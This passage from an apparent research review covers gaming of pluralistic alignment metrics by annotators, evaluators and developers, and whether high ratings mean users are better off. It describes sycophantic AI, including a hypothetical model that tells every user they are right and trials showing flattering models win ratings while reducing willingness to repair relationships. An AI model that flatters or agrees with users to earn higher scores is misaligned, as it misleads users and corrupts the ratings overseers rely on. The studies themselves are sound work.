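If Anna and Ben are both honest, the method chooses A, because its lowest value is higher than B's. If Anna claims that each unit of warmth costs her a point, A appears to be worth nothing to her, and the method chooses B. Her true return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while Ben's falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The example assumes that the model always gives the same response. If it could mix the two, the method would choose B four times in seven, and Anna's true return would still rise, to about 0.64.

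The same lie works against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximizes average welfare using cautious estimates of what people want. Suppose Ben values only warmth, at one point per unit. Response A is worth 1/2 to Anna and 1/2 to Ben, for a total of 1. Response B is worth 3/4 to Anna and nothing to Ben. Anna's false report cuts A's apparent total to 1/2, so the method switches to B. She gains 1/4 and Ben loses 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one dishonest annotator among many reduces average welfare almost to zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

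These results prove that misreporting can benefit an annotator, but they aren't evidence that annotators do it. To benefit, Anna needs to know what Ben wants and which responses are available, and the method has to learn both annotators' reported values accurately. A contractor who sees a few hundred comparisons would rarely know that much. An organized group on a public voting site might have a better chance. Arena has filtered out voters with statistically anomalous patterns since September 2025, but such a filter can miss people who lie consistently and might remove some with unusual tastes.

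Annotators may be careless more often than they are strategic. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose paying annotators a bonus that depends on how consistently they answer. They prove that, in their model, a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality works better than a fixed sum for passing a threshold. With ten times as many checks, the developer's loss from not observing quality directly falls to about a tenth under the rising bonus, but only to a little over a quarter under the fixed one. A bonus for consistency encourages effort but not honesty, because an annotator who lied consistently would still receive all of it.

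### What does it cost to make honesty the best policy?

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, where k is the number of annotators.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, if a voting rule without randomness can produce at least three different outcomes and nobody can manipulate it, the rule must always follow one fixed voter. Suppose the fixed voter is one of ten annotators. Their favourite response is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the other nine, while another response is worth almost 1 to all ten. The rule picks the favourite, so the average value is about 0.1 instead of almost 1.

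Choosing a voter at random doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each of the ten annotators has a different favourite that is worthless to the others, and all ten share a second choice they like almost as much. A random voter's favourite still gives an average of about 0.1, and the rule never picks the second choice, which would please everyone.

Model Q shows a milder version of this loss. If it draws one of the 100 people at random and argues for the position that person reports, nobody can gain by lying, because a false report only makes their own view less likely to be chosen. On the rescaled ratings, Q averages 0.46 and R averages 0.70, so Q's average is about two-thirds of R's in this population. The bound of 1/k describes the worst possible population, not a typical one.

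To reduce the loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each annotator values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a model that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. Suppose five annotators value humour at −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 2. If the last annotator claims a value of 100 instead, the median stays at 0.5, while the mean rises from 0.46 to about 20.

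With enough comparisons from each annotator, the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero. But this guarantee assumes that people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. A real model may not be able to add detail without adding length.

The median can also fail to reflect a minority's strong preferences. The researchers' proof treats the median and the mean as nearly equal when there are many annotators, which isn't true of lopsided populations. In the Pell Grant example, most users lose a little from a mention of the grant and a few gain a lot. The mean benefit is +1.2 but the median is −1, so a median rule would leave the grant out no matter how many annotators took part.

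### Evaluators who choose the questions and groups

An evaluator can change a result without altering any model or rating. Suppose the 60 supporters of a full phone ban include 30 who want pupils to hand in their phones and 30 who would let pupils keep them switched off in their bags. If the evaluator treats these groups as separate clusters, R satisfies both, and its coverage rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

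| Clusters | P's coverage | R's coverage | R's weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three positions | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.90 |
| Full-ban group split in two | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.90 |
| No-ban group split in two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.90 |
| Lessons-only and no-ban groups merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.60 |

Weighting clusters by size removes the effect of splitting a group whose parts rate the response alike, but it doesn't protect against merging. If the 30 supporters of a lessons-only ban are put in the same cluster as the ten people who want no ban, their average rating of R is 3.5, below the threshold of 4, so R loses credit for all 40.

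An algorithm forms OvertonBench's clusters, but someone still chooses the algorithm and its settings. Worst-group satisfaction also depends on how the evaluator chooses to group people. Dividing them by age instead of opinion raises P's score from 1 to 3.4.

The choice of questions can raise a score too. A model that always gives the majority's answer to questions with two options has a survey match of 0.90 when people divide 90/10 and 0.55 when they divide 55/45. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, it averages 0.725, and an evaluator who drops the divisive ones raises that to 0.90. An evaluator could easily do this by accident by leaving out questions the model refuses, because models tend to refuse the divisive ones. Response options can also determine the result. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral answer, GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared.

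Evaluators can defend against these problems by registering the questions, groups and scoring method before they see any results. They can't name opinion clusters in advance, but they can fix the clustering algorithm and its settings. Registration stops people from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards, but someone who already knows how a model behaves can still register a test that suits it. Publishing each person's ratings under an anonymous identifier would let others try different groupings, although a person's combined opinions can reveal who they are.

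### Which metrics are easiest to game?

| Metric | A cheap way to raise it | Evidence | Main defence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey match | Train on published survey results | Training raises the match; use for gaming is a possibility | New questions and a check of ordinary replies | Two-sided replies that fit no option |
| Coverage scored by a language model | List more views or write at greater length | Happened during a training experiment | Human raters and a validity check | Real views that are missing from a small sample |
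| Coverage by cluster | Split a satisfied group | Follows from the formula | Prevalence weights and a fixed clustering method | Merged groups |
| Win rate | Publish the best of many variants, or enter a special version | Both happened; the gain from luck is disputed | New votes on the released model | Private votes that stay in the score |
| Worst-group satisfaction | Choose groups that hide dissatisfaction, or exaggerate dissatisfaction as an annotator | Arithmetic and proofs only | Groups fixed in advance; median-based rules | Groups nobody thought of; minorities with strong preferences |

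Survey match is probably the easiest score for a developer to game, because the target is often public and the developer can check progress without asking anyone. Raising a human win rate requires either people's votes or a good prediction of what they like. Worst-group satisfaction is harder for a developer to inflate, because the worst-served group has to give higher ratings, but it gives annotators more reason to exaggerate. The gap between groups is easier to manipulate, because making the better-served groups less satisfied shrinks it.

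Reporting several metrics together makes some gaming visible. After P's developer tunes it to the survey, P's match is a perfect 1.00, but its worst-group satisfaction is still 1. A developer who lengthens replies to raise coverage may see ratings fall if readers dislike the extra text. This check fails when the scores share a flaw. For example, padded replies could raise both coverage and ratings if the same lenient LLM judge supplies both scores.

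## Do higher scores mean that people are better off?

A model can earn high scores without any gaming and still do its users little good. A fifth model, T, could find out what each of the 100 people thinks about phones in schools and tell them they are right. Everyone would rate its replies 5, so its mean rating and worst-group satisfaction would both be perfect, and it would beat P, Q and R in head-to-head votes. If it also answered the survey in the proportions 60/30/10, its survey match would be 1.00. But nobody would have heard an argument they didn't already accept, and a parent who must soon vote on the school's rules would be no better prepared.

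### Four meanings of welfare

Whether T serves people well depends on what counts as being better off. Researchers who write about users' welfare may mean any of the following:

- *An immediate rating* is how much a person likes a reply when they read it.
- *A choice in use* is which model a person goes on talking to, or whether they act on its advice.
- *Later endorsement* is whether the person still approves of the reply weeks afterwards, or once they know how things turned out.
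- *A measured outcome* is a change in someone's decisions, relationships, knowledge or health, recorded separately from their opinion of the model.

Several papers use "welfare" to mean the first of these, or something even further from people's lives. In PRISM's sampling experiment, Kirk and colleagues defined welfare as a model's average rating or how often people chose it. The "social welfare" that Ding and colleagues maximize depends on how accurately the training labels match each persona's preferences. Both definitions are explicit and suit the papers' purposes. But a result stated in these terms can't show that ratings track anything else, because welfare is defined by the ratings or preferences themselves.

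| Metric | What it records | Evidence about later outcomes in the studies discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| Survey match | No user's reaction | None |
| Viewpoint coverage | Immediate rating of how well a reply represents one's view | None |
| Average rating | Immediate rating | Randomized trials lasting up to four weeks |
| Win rate | Immediate choice between replies | Indirect, from trials of models that people tend to choose |
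| Worst-group satisfaction | Immediate rating, by group | None |

### What people say they want and how they rate

PRISM lets researchers compare people's general priorities with their judgments of particular replies. Before talking to any model, participants rated how important it was that a model be factual, creative, safe and so on. After each conversation, they rated their favourite opening reply on the same qualities and rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing it. These two sets of ratings correlated strongly, except on safety, but both correlated only weakly with the priorities people had stated beforehand.

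Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversation, the models on offer or the design of the task may explain the weak link between people's stated priorities and their later ratings. Someone who values creativity in general may not need it when asking about abortion law. The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, and this lack of variation can weaken a correlation. The weak link means that a developer who trained on the ratings would be aiming at something different from one who trained on the stated priorities, but it doesn't show that the ratings contradict people's real values or that the stated priorities are the better guide.

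The researchers also warn that satisfying people's preferences may not be the same as promoting their well-being. People can prefer something that is bad for them because they are short-sighted or lack information. For example, the researchers cite participants who want human-like chatbots despite evidence of harm. A preference can also conflict with other people's interests.

### When people learn how things turned out

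Shopping is a simple way to test whether people still endorse advice later, because buyers soon discover whether it was good. In the human study in *RLHS* (2025), participants used a chatbot to decide whether to buy a product and immediately rated their satisfaction. They then learned more about the outcome, rated their satisfaction again, and chose whether to keep or return anything they had bought.

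A model trained on immediate feedback scored slightly higher in immediate ratings (3.74) than one trained on simulated hindsight. After people learned the outcome, their satisfaction with the first model fell sharply, and the hindsight-trained model scored much higher, at 3.71. A leaderboard based on the immediate ratings would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Disagreements about values are rarely settled this way. A buyer can find out that a camera lacks a feature they needed, but a parent has no similar way to find out that phones should stay in school. Later endorsement is also a poor test when the model has changed what someone believes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted, often to partners or relatives,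 and many soon regretted it. In about 50 others, users had come to believe things such as elaborate conspiracy theories and had often acted on them. Most of these users expressed no regret, so they would presumably have endorsed the conversation if asked later.

The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, also examined conversations from ordinary use in which users had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example because the model scripted every message in a user's romance. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The system mostly detected a risk of harm rather than actual harm, and users who press feedback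 buttons may differ from those who don't.

### Models that agree with the user

Experiments can separate the effect of a model's behaviour from differences between the people who use it. Several have tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user whether or not this is warranted. Model T is an extreme case of sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict between people, imagined being the person asking for advice, and read a reply that either supported or criticized that person's behaviour. In the other, 800 participants talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. All the answers below are on seven-point scales.

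| Effect of the sycophantic model | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who selected models by ratings would therefore choose the one that made people less inclined to apologize or change their behaviour.

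It is less certain whether this made the participants worse off. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not what people went on to do. The imagined conflicts came from Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, but nobody independently judged who was at fault in the real ones, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiments do show that every metric based on users' ratings leaves out the other person in the quarrel.

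Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that agreement might be harmful.

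People found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and felt more understood by it. But by the end they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Most researchers would call this difference of 0.20 standard deviations small. They spent no less time with other people, and their general mood was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered the satisfaction measure only as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

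In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the choices. Because more than half put it first, it would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote and have the highest win rate. Many who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

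### Companionship

A model can also win high ratings by being friendly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They altered a Llama model internally to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed feelings and sought a relationship with the user. They then assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

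After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the relationship-avoiding ones. Most preference data comes from single conversations, and here such data would have overstated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking versions more than twofold.

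The more engaging models did not measurably improve people's health. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined scores for depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This interval rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm over the month. The models also had no clear effect on loneliness and social connection. The relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future.

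Participants' ratings of helpfulness matched the health results better than their ratings of engagement did. On average, they found the warm and cool versions equally helpful, and there was no difference in health. But asking "Was this helpful?" instead of "Did you enjoy this?" would not be enough to solve the problem for developers. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people also judged the sycophantic model more helpful, and their satisfaction with other people still fell.

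Longer studies exist, but they are observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later, when only 439 responded. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but no correction can fully rule out that people whose lives were already getting worse turned to chatbots more.

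### Advice fitted to the person

If serving people who disagree means giving each of them a different answer, trials of personalization come closest to testing this directly. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. For half of those seeking advice, the model had access to their demographics and their answers to questions about their situation.

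Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, but the group's well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, it had been slightly worse. A high rate of following advice therefore doesn't show that people are better off. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group, so the difference may be due to the kind of person who follows advice.

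Personalization helped a little. It raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and participants who received personalized advice scored 0.05 higher at follow-up on an index built from ten measures of health, mood and satisfaction. The gain only brought them level with the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think it offset the harm of dwelling on a personal problem and did not make people better off than they would otherwise have been. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the comparison can't show how they would have fared without a conversation.

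*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day Google DeepMind study of personalization with 992 participants. Each day, participants talked about relationships with a model that had their answers to a long questionnaire, one that had their earlier conversations, or one that had no information about them. They clearly noticed the tailoring, but it made no detectable difference to how useful they came to find the model, their regret about sharing information or making decisions, or their confidence in their own abilities.

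On the first day, people were less inclined to take advice from either personalized model, even though the one with a memory had nothing stored yet. The instruction to personalize seems to have changed that model's manner before it had any information for tailoring its advice. After five days of asking a chatbot for advice, people in every group except the one using the questionnaire version felt less comfortable asking human experts.

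Akbulut and colleagues' study was too small to settle the matter. They planned it to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it would probably have missed a benefit as small as the one in the UK trial. Neither study compared models that differed in how well they served people with opposing values.

### Do the effects differ between groups?

An average effect on well-being, like an average rating, can hide a badly served group. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had much the same effect after they accounted for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. In the three-week trial, the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness and their earlier trust in AI did not alter the effect on any of the main outcomes. Satisfaction with social life was not a main outcome, so the trial does not show whether the decline in it occurred mostly among some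 people.

For 23% of participants in the companionship trial, sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month while their liking for the model fell, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependency. Relationship-seeking models produced about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of relationship-avoiding ones. In the UK advice trial, religious people, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, but this doesn't show that they gained or lost more from it.

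Trials of this size are weak tests of such differences. Researchers need about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two halves of a sample as to detect an overall effect of the same size. They need even more when one of the groups makes up only a tenth of the sample.

### Should developers train for well-being instead?

Because people can approve of responses that don't benefit them, *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. The proposal keeps ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarizing, where people can judge success immediately.

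Their argument is that annotators judge one reply at a time, and a reply that agrees with the user tends to feel better at that moment. They describe someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but together they can put off an honest look at the situation for weeks, and no judgment of a single reply would ever count against them. The researchers suggest asking willing users, days or weeks later, about regret and progress towards their goals, and using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. As training signals, they propose three options of increasing cost:

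1. Score each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective.
2. Train a model to predict how a whole conversation will turn out, and reward replies that improve the prediction.
3. Collect real outcomes and train on comparisons between whole conversations, preferring those that led to less regret or greater clarity.

The trials show that people can like a model and follow its advice without benefiting. They did not test the proposed remedy, which is to train a model on users' later well-being. The shopping study comes closest, but the hindsight used in its training was simulated.

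A more basic objection is paternalism. If users prefer one answer and a developer decides that another is better for them, the developer has imposed its own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see brief reasons whenever the model challenged them, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. Users could also choose whether the model carries out their requests, works through questions with them, or challenges them. They concede that this doesn't remove paternalism entirely, since defaults and labels also steer people.

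When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice, most took the sycophantic model, and the researchers conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough. The people who most need an honest answer may be the least likely to switch on an optional mode that provides it. Changing the default would reach them, but developers could then no longer answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users chose the mode. Sharma and colleagues take a stricter line on paternalism. They argue that people have to discover their own values, so an assistant that substitutes its judgment for the user's risks disempowering them even when the aim is to help.

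Some outcomes involve much less outside judgment than others. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people assess their lives by their own standards, and they do much the same when asked about regret. But counting willingness to repair a relationship as a good outcome means assuming that the relationship is worth repairing, and people with different values will disagree about that. A developer that trained for outcomes like this would again face the question of whose preferences the model serves, this time preferences about what makes a life go well.

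### Does it help to see one's view in an answer?

Viewpoint coverage could benefit people in at least three ways. Someone who finds their view in an answer may feel respected. Someone who reads about other views may understand the issue better. And people whose view is unpopular may gain when others hear it, even if they never use the chatbot themselves. The ratings that Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected are mainly evidence about the first benefit. Those ratings can't show whether a supporter of strict gun laws learned anything from reading the case against such laws.

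Model T shows how much the benefits can differ. If each person rated only the reply they received, all three groups would feel fully represented. But each reply contains only one of the three positions, so T covers no more than Model P under the strict definition, which applies to a single response.

The three-week trial offers some indirect evidence about both kinds of benefit. People who felt more understood by the sycophantic model did not later feel more understood by other people, and they showed no more intellectual humility. Ibrahim and colleagues designed the neutral model to present several perspectives without taking sides. It was less popular but left people more satisfied with their social lives, which is mildly encouraging for Overton pluralism. However, the conversations were about private dilemmas, not public controversies, and the researchers did not measure how many viewpoints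 the replies covered.

### Does anyone gain when a model matches public opinion?

Researchers who simulate survey respondents benefit from a close survey match, but it is hard to name anyone else who does. Model Q matches the population perfectly but has the lowest mean rating of the original three models.

The best argument for matching concerns its effect on society as a whole. If millions of people consult a model that always argues for a full ban, it may push them all the same way, whereas Q would leave the spread of opinion roughly as it was. Anderson and colleagues make the related point that current training focuses on individual users' satisfaction and largely ignores effects on polarization and on the facts that people share. Individual ratings and well-being scores would not measure this kind of benefit. Preserving the existing spread of opinion might not be a benefit where it rests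 on prejudice or error.

### A trial that would test the metrics

None of the studies discussed here tests whether survey match, viewpoint coverage or worst-group satisfaction predicts how people fare later. For coverage, a suitable trial could work as follows:

1. Recruit people who face a real decision on which opinions differ, such as parents about to vote on a school's phone rules. Record their opinions, knowledge, well-being and demographics.
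2. Build several versions of one model that cover different shares of the viewpoints but are equally accurate, long and friendly. Confirm the coverage scores with separate raters.
3. Assign participants to versions at random and let them use the model for several weeks.
4. Collect ratings after each conversation. One and three months later, test whether participants can state the other side's arguments fairly, whether they stand by their vote, and how they get on with people who disagree.
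5. Compare the results across opinion clusters and social groups that the researchers named in advance.

The versions should raise coverage in more than one way. For example, some could add a sentence for each view, and others a full argument for each. If only the full arguments make people better off, the coverage score is a poor measure of benefit, because both methods raise it.

Researchers would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the effect on social satisfaction. They would need about 6,300 per version to detect an effect of 0.05. To detect the larger effect within a group that makes up 10% of the population, they would need about 3,900 people per version, unless they recruited extra members of that group.

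A trial of worst-group satisfaction could use the same design, comparing the version with the highest mean rating to the one with the highest rating from its least satisfied group, and follow the worst-served group most closely. Survey match needs a different design because its most likely benefit concerns how opinion spreads through a community. Researchers would have to assign whole schools or towns to each model and, a year or more later, compare how varied their opinions were and how well people who disagreed got along.
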